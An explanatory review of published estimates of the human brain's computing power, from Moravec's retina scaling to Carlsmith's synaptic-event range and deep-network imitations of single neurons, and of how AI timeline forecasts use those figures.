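# Estimates of the brain's computing power and what they imply for AI timelines

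## What brain compute estimates measure and how forecasts use them

Researchers have for decades estimated the human brain's computing power, meaning how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to perform to do what a brain does. Published estimates range from about 1e12 (a one followed by twelve zeros) to about 1e43, mostly because researchers disagree about which events in the brain count as computing. Some forecasters use one of these estimates to predict when advanced AI will arrive, reasoning that machines will match people once computers are powerful enough, or once developers can afford to train a system of about the brain's size.

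Suppose neuroscientists found that the usual estimate of the brain's computing power was too low by a factor of a million (six orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). Whether that should change anyone's AI forecast depends on what the estimate measures and how the forecast uses it. People who quote these estimates are often vague about both.

### The brain's parts and the computer's units

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A neuron receives most of its input on its dendrites, branches that lead to the cell body. Proteins in its outer membrane, called ion channels, open and close to let charged atoms through, which changes the voltage across the membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along a fibre to the cell's synapses, its junctions with other neurons.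 There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, or roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, and their strengths change with experience.

Those counts appear in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a long survey for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. The textbook picture leaves out a good deal, including non-neuronal cells, which may also process information, and chemicals that diffuse through whole brain regions. Part of the dispute is how much compute these would add.

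Computation is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as an addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number performed each second. In 2020 a V100, a processor common in AI work, cost about $10,000 and performed 1e14 FLOP/s, while the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku cost about a billion dollars and performed about 4e17. Computers also need other resources, such as memory. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, the machine lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store every synapse's strength, so the program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes such problems away, so we can't tell from a FLOP/s figure alone whether a particular machine would be sufficient.

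The distinction between running compute and training compute matters more for forecasting. Running compute is the FLOP/s that a finished AI model uses while it works. Training compute is the total FLOP that developers use to produce the model, which is large because training means running the model many times. An image classifier called ResNet-152 needs about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture, but its training took about 1e19, a billion times as much. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about five million games of Go against itself during training. An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s bears directly on running compute, but getting from there to training compute takes further assumptions.

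### Simulating, sufficing and the minimum

Three different questions hide behind the phrase "the computing power of the brain".

Some estimates measure the compute needed to simulate a brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), who reviewed progress towards whole brain emulation, describe the goal as a model that matches the brain's internal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". The compute needed depends on that choice. Modelling every ion channel takes far more than modelling only the spikes, and both choices are valid. The same problem arises with ordinary chips. Simulating a V100 transistor by transistor would take many more than 1e14 FLOP/s, although the chip itself delivers no more than that.

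Forecasters mostly want to know how much compute would be *enough* to do the brain's tasks by any method, so this is the kind of brain estimate that matters for forecasting. Carlsmith treats a task as a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and producing, within an hour, code that solves it. The machine doesn't have to resemble a brain inside or be conscious.

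Carlsmith uses an analogy to distinguish the minimum compute needed from an amount that is sufficient. Someone wants to build a bridge across a river and wonders whether there are enough bricks. Only one such bridge exists. By counting its bricks, or by working out how many bricks could replace its steel, the builder might establish that 100,000 are enough. The builder still wouldn't know how many fewer a more skilled builder could use, because a single example doesn't show the limits of bridge-building.

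The million-fold increase in the brain estimate removes a reason to think that AI can get by on modest compute, but it doesn't show that AI needs more. AI might match the brain's abilities with less compute than the brain uses, just as a new bridge might need fewer bricks than an old one.

How far the brain's compute exceeds the minimum needed for its tasks depends on how efficient evolution made it. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith on the survey, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. For those tasks, the brain's compute would be near the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim. Sandberg (2016), by contrast, in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, calls the resources used in brain computation "merely a proof of existence": some system does these tasks with those resources, and others might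 need far less. He points out that a computer sorts a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour. But brains are very bad at sorting, and Christiano's claim is about tasks they do well, so both could be right.

### The published figures

The most common way to estimate the brain's computing power is to pick a kind of event in the brain, work out how many occur each second, and multiply by the number of calculations assigned to each one. The physicist Max Tegmark did this with synaptic events. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar also included the computation needed for learning and firing. For an upper estimate, the inventor Ray Kurzweil allowed a thousand calculations per synaptic event to cover dendritic computation, the processing of inputs in a neuron's branches before they reach the cell body. The philosopher Paul Thagard counted proteins instead, and the neuroscientist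 Henry Markram estimated the computing power needed to simulate the brain's molecules in real time.

Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scales up the computing power that job takes to the size of the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) gives a separate estimate for each level of detail at which a brain might be simulated, and does not argue for a single number. Carlsmith collected all of these figures.

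| Author | Year | Level of detail | Figure per second | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1998 | Edge and motion detection in the retina, scaled up by volume | 1e14 | instructions |
| Tegmark | 2017 | Synaptic events | 1e15 | FLOP |
| Sarpeshkar | 2010 | Synaptic events, learning and firing (a lower bound) | 6e16 | FLOP |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Synaptic events with dendritic computation (an upper figure) | 1e19 | calculations |
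| Thagard | 2002 | Proteins | 1e21 | calculations |
| Markram | 2018 | Molecules, simulated in real time | 4e29 | FLOP |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | From populations of neurons to the random behaviour of single molecules | 1e15 to 1e43 | FLOP |

The estimates use different units, and an instruction, a calculation and a FLOP are not equivalent. Sandberg calls such comparisons "apples-to-oranges" but adds that the mismatch may not matter much when everyone is working in orders of magnitude. That seems reasonable here, since the estimates in the table span twenty-nine orders of magnitude.

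A worse problem is that the rows estimate different quantities. Markram's figure is the compute needed to run a simulation, while Moravec's is a guess at what would suffice to do the brain's work. In 2012 Markram gave 1e18 for a very detailed simulation, more than eleven orders of magnitude below his 2018 figure, which is for a simulation at the molecular level. He need not have changed his mind about the brain in between. So the table is a poor measure of how far experts disagree about any one quantity. Sandberg and Bostrom report an informal poll of people who had chosen to attend a brain emulation workshop. It put the necessary level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons, at 1e18 FLOP/s, and the brain's metabolic chemistry, at 1e25, which is still a range of seven orders of magnitude.

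Agreement among the low estimates also deserves some suspicion. Carlsmith lists nine estimates between about 1e12 and 1e17 that all multiply a number of synapses by a firing rate. They differ mainly in the values they use, so if the method is wrong, all nine are wrong. Later writers often treat this cluster as the whole literature. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses 1e16 FLOP/s as a yardstick for civilisations' computing capacity and gives the published range as 1e15 to 1e17, citing Sandberg and Bostrom among others, although Sandberg and Bostrom's own figures go up to 1e43. Sharma does grant that the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer".

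### The early hardware forecasts

The first forecasters to use these numbers estimated the brain's computing power, extended the trend in computing prices to find when a machine that powerful would become affordable, and expected humanlike AI at about that date.

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying signals about edges or motion in one patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. Multiplying the three gives 1e9 instructions per second for the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 1e14 instructions per second for the whole brain. As a check, Moravec used Deep Blue, the chess computer that had beaten Garry Kasparov in 1997 and whose chess hardware worked at about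 a thirtieth of that speed. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of a brain's power to chess. This check is weak because nobody had an independent measure of that fraction. Carlsmith finds that scaling by mass, volume, energy use, or counts of neurons or synapses gives multipliers from 1e3 to 1e6, which would put the whole-brain estimate anywhere from 1e12 to 1e15 instructions per second.

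Moravec then predicted that 1e14 instructions per second would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s, cheap enough for building a machine with human abilities to make economic sense. The V100's price in 2020 suggests that his hardware forecast was not far off. Kurzweil put the brain at 1e16 calculations per second and, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the book by the research group AI Impacts, he expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029 and a technological singularity in about 2045, a date based largely on extrapolating hardware progress.

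In forecasts of this kind, a higher brain estimate means a later date for AI. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a million dollars' worth of ordinary computers could simulate the whole brain at different levels of detail. Their dates, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, are 2042 at the earliest for a spiking network and 2087 for a model of the brain's metabolic chemistry. Moravec showed the same link with a toy model in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, during a 1998 exchange with the economist Robin Hanson. The model starts with a computer that performs 1e8 instructions per second, sets the level for full human performance at 1e14, and assumes that the cost of computing halves every year. Closing this millionfold gap takes about twenty halvings, so AI arrives in year 20. If the brain estimate were another million times higher, AI would arrive in year 40.

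### The software objection

The standard objection, which predates Moravec's paper, is that a computer as powerful as a brain does nothing without the right software, and that finding the software might be the hard part. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought existing computers were already sufficient and that AI still needed theoretical advances, which he put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Kurzweil gave the problem a full chapter of his 2005 book, and in an interview, Edge's *The Singularity*, he called the question of software "more controversial" than that of hardware.

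Hanson objected most forcefully to the claim that computing power sets the pace of AI progress. Moravec had supported the claim with fields such as chess, speech recognition and image recognition, where performance had risen with computer speed. Hanson replied that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought processing power limited progress there, and had chosen problems they thought were limited by knowledge instead. He saw no reason for progress on those problems to follow the price of chips. He also argued that if computing power set the pace, firing most AI researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest would speed up progress.

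Moravec held that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time, and that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computation. But on the mass firing, Moravec conceded a good deal of Hanson's point. In the toy model, ten researchers with supercomputers would have adequate hardware by year 14 instead of year 20, but Moravec thought ten people could not get through enough trial and error by then. If trial and error is a separate input, a forecaster needs to know both when brain-level hardware will arrive and how much searching it takes to find the software.

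Machine learning made it possible to quantify part of that search. Training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand, so a forecast that includes training compute partly accounts for the difficulty of the software. Attention therefore moved from the compute needed to run a humanlike AI to the much larger amount needed to train one. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used brain estimates to help work out what training such systems would take, and Carlsmith wrote the survey partly to inform that investigation. Because training consists of running a model many times, a model that needs more compute to run generally needs more to train as well. A million-fold revision to a brain estimate would therefore still matter to such a forecast, but only to the extent that the AI has to use about as much compute as the brain estimate, and the link Carlsmith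 draws between brains and AI doesn't guarantee that it does.

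## The view that counting synaptic events is enough

If the brain computes mainly by passing spikes across synapses, its computing power may be modest by modern computing standards. Carlsmith makes the fullest case for this view. He finds it plausible that 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s is enough to do what a human brain does, and thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 is enough. He puts the chance that it takes more than 1e21 at under 10%.

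The case starts from the claim that the processes inside a neuron can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A model that responds to incoming signals as the neuron would can therefore replace it, no matter how much of its internal chemistry the model omits. Carlsmith first encountered this idea through Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.

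This specifies what a modeller has to reproduce, but not how hard that is. A problem that is short to state can still take a lot of computation to solve. Factoring one number of about 800 bits, for example, took some 900 years of processor time. So the view also needs evidence that neurons do simple things with their inputs. Carlsmith looks for it in the events at synapses, the process that determines when neurons fire, learning, and the brain's other signals.

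### The sum

The core of the estimate is one multiplication:

(1e14 to 1e15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event) = 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s

The synapse count is uncertain by a factor of ten partly because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death.

Firing rates are harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several early estimates used about that rate as an average. Nick Bostrom, for instance, assumed 100 spikes a second at every synapse to reach his 1998 figure of 1e17 operations per second. Recordings from living animals mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second. Even these rates may be too high, because the usual recording methods tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex rarely fire.

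The best evidence for a low average firing rate comes from the brain's limited energy supply. After each spike, a neuron uses energy to pump charged atoms back across its membrane. Lennie (2003) calculated that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has enough energy for an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. Assumptions that understate the energy used per spike raised this only to 0.94. At 1.8 spikes per neuron per second, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 it would use more than the whole body. Carlsmith gives these calculations the most weight and settles on 0.1 to 1.

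Lennie's figures cover only the cortex, and about 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The omission matters less than that share suggests, because most cerebellar neurons have comparatively few synapses and the cerebellum uses less than a tenth of the brain's energy. If the true average were 10 spikes a second, the top of the range would rise to 1e18.

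The low figure of one FLOP per event comes from modeling a synapse as a single stored number, its weight. When a spike arrives, the model adds the weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. No multiplication is needed, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. Artificial neural networks multiply each weight by the activity of the sending unit, but that activity corresponds to a firing rate, which a real neuron needs several spikes to convey.

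The addition doesn't have to be very precise either. Bartol and colleagues (2015) estimated that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. (Sharma gives this as 4.7 distinguishable states, which would be little more than 2 bits.) A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers, but Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough.

The high figure of 100 FLOP allows for more complicated synapses. The channels that a spike opens take time to close, so its effect on the voltage fades along a curve, whose shape can determine whether several inputs add up to a new spike. Sarpeshkar allots 40 FLOP per event to computing this curve over 20 milliseconds. Two experts told Carlsmith that a model could probably summarise the curve with little computation or leave it out. Synapses also release their chemicals somewhat at random, which takes little computation to imitate if the randomness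 follows a simple distribution. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thought it an open question whether the brain manipulates this randomness in more complicated ways.

### The cost of deciding when to fire

Determining when neurons fire takes about as much computation as processing synaptic events, even though the brain has at least a thousand synapses for every neuron. The synaptic estimate counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, about once a second or less, while a typical neuron model recalculates the neuron's state hundreds or thousands of times a second. The amount needed to determine firing depends on the neuron model, as these totals for 1e11 neurons show.

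| Neuron model | What it does | FLOP per step | Length of step | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit | Passes on the sum of its inputs if the sum is above zero, as in many artificial networks | 1 | 10 ms | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich model | Reproduces many firing patterns of real neurons with two equations | 13 | 1 ms | 1e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | Tracks the currents through several kinds of ion channel | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1e17 |

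Carlsmith treats the Izhikevich model as a reasonable default. It can reproduce behaviour that some simpler models miss, such as the gradual slowing of a neuron's firing under constant input, with about a hundredth of the computation that the Hodgkin-Huxley model requires. He thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more than is needed, and his impression is that many computational neuroscientists with a view on the matter would agree. This impression is only modest evidence, because he did not interview a representative sample and suspects that his way of finding people favoured those sympathetic to low estimates.

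Simple models predict spikes with some success. In a review by Naud and Gerstner, such models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, which are common in the cortex. The experimenters had injected a fluctuating current into the bodies of cells kept in a dish, so the test bypassed whatever the dendrites do with their inputs.

Nobody knows how accurate such predictions need to be, either. Carlsmith points out that someone could predict the common sounds, changes in volume and turn-taking in a conversation without being able to produce one meaningful sentence. Similarly, a model that predicts most spikes correctly might miss the ones that matter. One group used a large deep network to imitate a single neuron, which suggests that modeling dendrites could also take far more compute than any model in the table.

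### Learning

A brain with fixed synaptic weights could do many things, but it could not learn new tasks, and learning is part of what a brain does. Researchers do not agree on how the brain learns, and Carlsmith considers this one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate. He estimates how much computation the learning rules that researchers have proposed would require.

The simplest learning rules are Hebbian, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. They take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, calculates how each weight should change to reduce the network's error. It does this with a backward pass that takes about as much compute as running the network forward, so it roughly doubles the total. Several of the experts favoured a figure close to this.

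A more elaborate model by Benna and Fusi (2016) gives each synapse several variables that interact and change at different speeds. It addresses the problem that synapses that change easily enough to form new memories also overwrite old ones. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that the model requires 2 to 30 times as much computation as one with a single number per synapse. When Kaplanis and colleagues (2018) added 30 such variables to each synapse of an artificial network, the running time increased only by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

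All of these fit within 100 FLOP per synaptic event if the starting model needs little compute. Second-order methods, which also take into account how the slope of the error changes, would not fit, because the compute they need grows much faster than the size of the network. But Carlsmith had not heard anyone argue that the brain uses them. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording raised a more serious challenge, suggesting that the brain might tune its ion channels as well as its synapses. There are many more channels than synapses, so this could require considerably more compute.

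Some learning is too slow to add much to the total. Over two weeks, adult mice lose and regrow only 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small bumps on dendrites where many synapses sit. Even if each change took a great deal of compute to model, these changes would add little to the compute needed for 1e14 synaptic events a second. Energy use also suggests that learning adds little. By Lennie's estimates, ordinary signalling uses more than half of the cortex's energy, leaving less than half for learning and everything else. If compute were proportional to energy use, including learning would less than double the total. This inference is weak, because a process that uses very little energy can still take a lot of compute to simulate.

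The estimates for synaptic events, firing decisions and learning are each about 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, but they do not confirm one another. Carlsmith explains that he started with one FLOP per synaptic event, then noticed that a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover many of the complications he had come across.

### Slow and diffuse signals

Neurons also signal without using ordinary synapses. They release neuropeptides, large molecules that spread through the fluid between cells and can reach targets hundreds of micrometres away. Neuropeptides influence behaviour, but even an essential process can take little computation to model. Leng and Ludwig (2008) estimate that a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of neuropeptide, and that cells producing the hormone oxytocin release about one packet every few seconds. In the same few seconds, a neuron firing once a second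 sends thousands of signals across its synapses. Neuropeptides also tend to act on whole populations of cells, so a model might not have to compute a separate signal for each cell.

Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also take part in some computation. In zebrafish, glial cells called astrocytes accumulate evidence that the animal's current actions aren't working and then trigger a change in behaviour. Newer counts show about one glial cell per neuron, rather than the ten that scientists long believed. Carlsmith reasons that if modelling a glial cell took as much computation as modelling a neuron, including all the glia would probably raise the estimate for the whole brain by less than a factor of two. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which makes it doubtful that glia do most of the brain's computation.

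This reasoning works only if slow processes can be separated from fast ones. Eve Marder, who studies the neural circuits of crabs and lobsters, told Carlsmith that the separation partly reflects the limits of experiments and computer models, and that in real nervous systems the two interact.

Gap junctions, channels that connect some neurons directly, are a harder case because they are fast. They pass on small voltage changes even without a spike, so a model may have to update them at every time step. With one-millisecond steps and one spike a second at ordinary synapses, each gap junction would need as many updates as a thousand synapses. Carlsmith has no firm count of gap junctions and relies mostly on the fact that experts treat their role as minor.

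### Charging per event or per time step

The same arithmetic could overturn the estimate if a simulation updates every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. With 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, that makes 1e17 to 1e18 updates a second. At one FLOP per update, the total starts at the top of Carlsmith's range, and at 100 FLOP it reaches 1e19 to 1e20 FLOP/s. Lennie's energy argument no longer lowers the total, because a silent synapse takes as much computation as an active one. Sandberg and Bostrom counted by time step, as did Markram, so the method is not unusual.

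The main reply is that a synapse with a fixed weight needs no computation when no spike arrives, because updating it would mean adding zero. A brain simulator that Ananthanarayanan and colleagues described in 2009 already worked this way, updating neurons at every clock tick but synapses only when spikes arrived. Much AI hardware does waste operations multiplying by zero, but Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem that some newer chips aim to solve. That is fair if the question is how much arithmetic the task requires. A forecaster who wants to know what ordinary chips can run may have to count some of the extra operations in the higher figure.

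A similar reduction in computation might be possible for neurons. Christiano suggested that a model could collect a neuron's inputs over several time steps and then work out all at once when the neuron would have fired. Sarpeshkar went further and counted computation for a firing decision only when the neuron fires, at 1,200 FLOP, the amount needed to run a Hodgkin-Huxley model for one millisecond. A neuron that fires once a second would then need 1,200 FLOP/s instead of 1.2 million.

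The reply is less convincing when a synapse keeps changing between spikes. The gradual fading of a spike's effect is manageable, because a program can add together effects that fade at the same rate and keep one running total for each neuron. Learning may not allow this shortcut. In a model like Benna and Fusi's, the variables at a synapse keep interacting after the spike has passed, and some forms of learning depend on timing differences of a few milliseconds. If human learning needs frequent updates of this kind at every synapse, it requires the higher compute budget even if ordinary signalling takes little compute. Counting events therefore looks justified for signalling but is still an assumption for learning.

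### Could 1e15 be too high?

Modelling every neuron might be wasteful. Single neurons are unreliable, and the brain seems to compensate by using many of them to represent the same quantity. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) report that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons can be described with only about ten variables. A digital computer doesn't have the brain's noise problem, so it might track those ten variables and ignore the individual cells. Carlsmith thinks this could greatly reduce the computation needed, and he puts it first on his list of topics for further work.

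The size of the savings is hard to judge, partly because updating ten variables correctly could still take a lot of computation. Laboratory animals also usually perform very simple tasks, often a choice between two options, and harder tasks may require more complex brain activity.

The brain also evolved under constraints that engineers can escape. Its parts are slow and unreliable, it has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and it grows from a genome too small to specify each synapse. Some of what the brain does may compensate for those limits. Some people born without a cerebellum reportedly have only mild impairments. Carlsmith doesn't lower the estimate for this reason, because tasks such as neurosurgery may well depend on the cerebellum, and leaving it out would probably not reduce the estimate by a full order of magnitude anyway.

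Overall, he finds the arguments for lower estimates stronger than those for higher ones. He also admits that the comparison is lopsided, because it is easier to show that an amount of computing power is enough than that it is necessary.

### The stated probabilities and later uses

Carlsmith gives detailed probabilities for a narrower quantity, the minimum compute needed to run a model that matches the brain's abilities and contains a counterpart for every neuron and synapse, each with roughly the same role as the original.

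| Compute required, FLOP/s | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 1e13 | 15% |
| 1e13 to 1e15 | 30% |
| 1e15 to 1e17 | 30% |
| 1e17 to 1e21 | 20% |
| Above 1e21 | 5% |

Carlsmith's median estimate for a neuron-by-neuron model is around 1e15, but his figures leave a one-in-four chance that it needs more than 1e17. One of the main reasons he gives is that synapses might have to be updated at every time step. His broader claim, that 1e15 is more likely than not enough, doesn't require the machine to work in any particular way, so it can be true even if a neuron-by-neuron model needs more.

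Researchers still use estimates of this kind, and some now use them to estimate the number of digital minds. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, cites Bostrom (2003) and Carlsmith (2025) as having done this with counts of basic operations. Shiller mainly counts individual AI systems instead, partly because a number of operations is hard to interpret without some sense of what it amounts to.

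Sharma equates one brain with 1e16 FLOP/s and estimates that the AI computing capacity of the world's data centres in 2024 equalled between 1e5 and 1e7 brains. He advises treating brain counts as accurate to within a factor of ten. Carlsmith assigns a probability of only 30% to the corresponding range, 1e15 to 1e17 FLOP/s per brain, for a neuron-by-neuron model.

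## The view that each neuron computes like a deep network

Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s comes mostly from treating each neuron as a point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total is large enough. In a real neuron, inputs arrive on dendrites, where they can interact before reaching the cell body. If those interactions do much of the brain's computing, a neuron is more like a small network than a single unit, and estimates based on point neurons could be much too low.

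In the best-known experiment on this question, researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem needed a deep artificial network to imitate one neuron. Multiplying that network's compute by the number of neurons in the brain gives about 2e21 FLOP/s, roughly a million times the 1e15 that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. Most of that gap comes from the kind of network the researchers used.

### How dendrites combine inputs

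A pyramidal neuron in the cortex receives thousands of inputs spread over many branches, called dendrites. Dendrites contain ion channels that open when the voltage rises, so enough input in one place can set off a local spike in the dendrite, whether or not the cell body then fires. If dendrites were plain cables, each input would cause a small voltage change that faded on its way to the cell body, and the cell would roughly add up whatever arrived.

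Many of these local spikes depend on NMDA receptors, which are channels at excitatory synapses (those that push a neuron towards firing). At the neuron's resting voltage, magnesium ions block these channels, so a chemical signal from another neuron has little effect on them. If neighbouring synapses have already raised the voltage, the block clears and current flows in, which raises the voltage further. So several inputs close together on one branch can have a much larger effect than the same inputs scattered across the cell. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, so a branch can combine inputs that arrive at different times.

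In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel modelled a pyramidal neuron as a two-layer network. Each branch adds up its own inputs and passes the total through a nonlinear function, and the cell body then does the same with the outputs of the branches. Such a cell can distinguish combinations of inputs that a point neuron cannot. But models of this kind were not designed to predict individual spikes to the millisecond from a realistic number of inputs, so they did not show how much more complicated a neuron might be.

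### Imitating a simulated neuron

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained artificial networks to predict a neuron's spikes. The neuron was a detailed computer simulation of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. The simulation divides the cell into 639 compartments, and each dendritic compartment contains up to a dozen kinds of ion channel. The researchers put one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every compartment, for 1,278 inputs in all. They then fed the cell random spikes, in amounts comparable to 8,000 excitatory synapses firing once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones firing four times a second. The cell fired about once a second on average.

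The researchers trained the artificial network to estimate, from recent inputs alone, whether the cell would fire in each millisecond. To check the method, they first used a simple point neuron as the target, and a network with a single hidden unit imitated it well. They found no fully connected network that fit the layer 5 cell well, but a temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 units did. This type of network slides a set of filters along the record of recent inputs.

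They scored predictions by a measure called AUC. Take one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it did not. AUC is the probability that the network gave the first a higher chance of containing a spike, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The seven-layer network scored 0.9911. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), puts the depth required at five to eight layers and adds that the network also predicted well on inputs quite unlike those in its training. David Beniaguev had expected three or four layers to be enough, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?*

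The researchers then removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell and increased its input to keep the firing rate about the same. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units scored 0.9913 on this cell, while a network of the same size scored 0.9769 on the cell with the receptors. So the elaborate shape of the dendrites and their other channels did not by themselves require a deep network. The need for depth came mainly from the NMDA receptors, as one would expect if local interactions between synapses make the cell hard to imitate.

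Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist, pointed out to Quanta Magazine that the experiment compares the network with a simulated neuron, not a real one. Nobody can record all the inputs and outputs of a real neuron, which may do things that the simulation leaves out. The AUC of 0.9911 is also less impressive than it looks, because the simulated neuron was silent for 999 milliseconds out of every thousand. Beniaguev and colleagues set their threshold so that the network wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds. That is about two false positives for every real spike, although some of them would be real spikes predicted a millisecond early or late. Both points suggest that faithfully imitating a real neuron could take more compute than this network uses.

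### From one neuron to the whole brain

Each of the 128 units in the network's first layer applies a weight to each of the 1,278 inputs at every time step its filter covers. In the other six layers, each unit does the same with the 128 units of the layer below. If the filters cover 35 milliseconds, the number of multiplications, each followed by an addition, is:

(1,278 × 35 × 128) + (6 × 128 × 35 × 128) ≈ 9e6 per millisecond

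Each multiplication with its addition counts as two FLOP, and the network repeats the calculation a thousand times a second, so imitating one cell takes about 2e10 FLOP/s. For 1e11 cells, the total is about 2e21 FLOP/s.

Readers of the paper have arrived at much lower numbers. The successful networks mostly had about 1,000 artificial neurons. St Jules (2021), in a forum post titled *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, took this to mean that people might be underestimating the computing power of animal brains by a factor of up to a thousand. But the number of artificial neurons is a poor measure of compute, because most of the computation is in the connections between them. Michael London, one of the experimenters, also warned that the figure does not make a biological neuron a thousand times as complex as an artificial one.

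In a reply to the post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimated the total at 1e17 FLOP/s. He guessed that the network had 100,000 parameters, about a hundredth of the actual number. He also multiplied incorrectly, since his figures of 1e8 FLOP/s per neuron and 1e11 neurons give 1e19 FLOP/s.

The cell count also needs correcting. Nautilus' *We may owe our intelligence to our unique neurons* half-jokingly suggests multiplying the power of a single cortical neuron by 86 billion. About 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of these are granule cells, which are tiny and lack the extensive dendrites of a layer 5 cell. The cerebellum's Purkinje cells do have very elaborate dendrites, but they are a small minority. Leaving out the cerebellum reduces the count to about 17 billion and the total to 3e20 FLOP/s. Even 17 billion is generous, since many neurons outside the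 cerebellum are smaller than the one in the experiment.

### A much smaller imitation

Beniaguev and colleagues described the size of their network as an upper bound on the cell's complexity. They had tried only two types of network, and their training might have missed a smaller one that worked just as well. They published their data so that others could look for it.

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presents a model, the ELM neuron, that keeps a small set of stored values that fade at different speeds. At each step, it takes in only the newest inputs and updates those values using a small network with one hidden layer. A convolutional network has no memory, so it has to reprocess recent inputs every millisecond. With 20 stored values and 53,000 parameters, the ELM neuron passed an AUC of 0.991, the standard for a good fit that Spieler and colleagues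 took from the original experiment.

They then used the cell's anatomy to make the model smaller. A version called Branch-ELM first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses, as a dendritic branch might, and passes only these totals to the small network. It needed about 8,000 parameters. A still smaller version, with 45 branches and 15 stored values, scored 0.9915 with 5,329 parameters.

The following totals assume that the network uses each parameter once per millisecond, which is roughly true of all four designs.

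| Network imitating the cell | Parameters | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for 1e11 cells | FLOP/s without the cerebellum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 9 million | 2e10 | 2e21 | 3e20 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 5e8 | 5e19 | 9e18 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 1e8 | 1e19 | 2e18 |
| Smallest Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 1e7 | 1e18 | 2e17 |

The simulated cell is the same in every row, yet the total falls by a factor of nearly 2,000. The 2e21 figure therefore depends more on how badly convolutional networks suit this job than on the neuron. With both corrections, the estimate is about 2e17 FLOP/s, just above the top of Carlsmith's range, and a better design might reduce it further.

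Even so, dendrites do something that a point neuron cannot reproduce, though a fairly small program can. When Spieler and colleagues fitted a standard point neuron to the same data, it scored only 0.9117, and letting its firing threshold adapt made no difference. The ELM neuron also did much worse without its hidden layer, and it needed at least 10 stored values to predict accurately.

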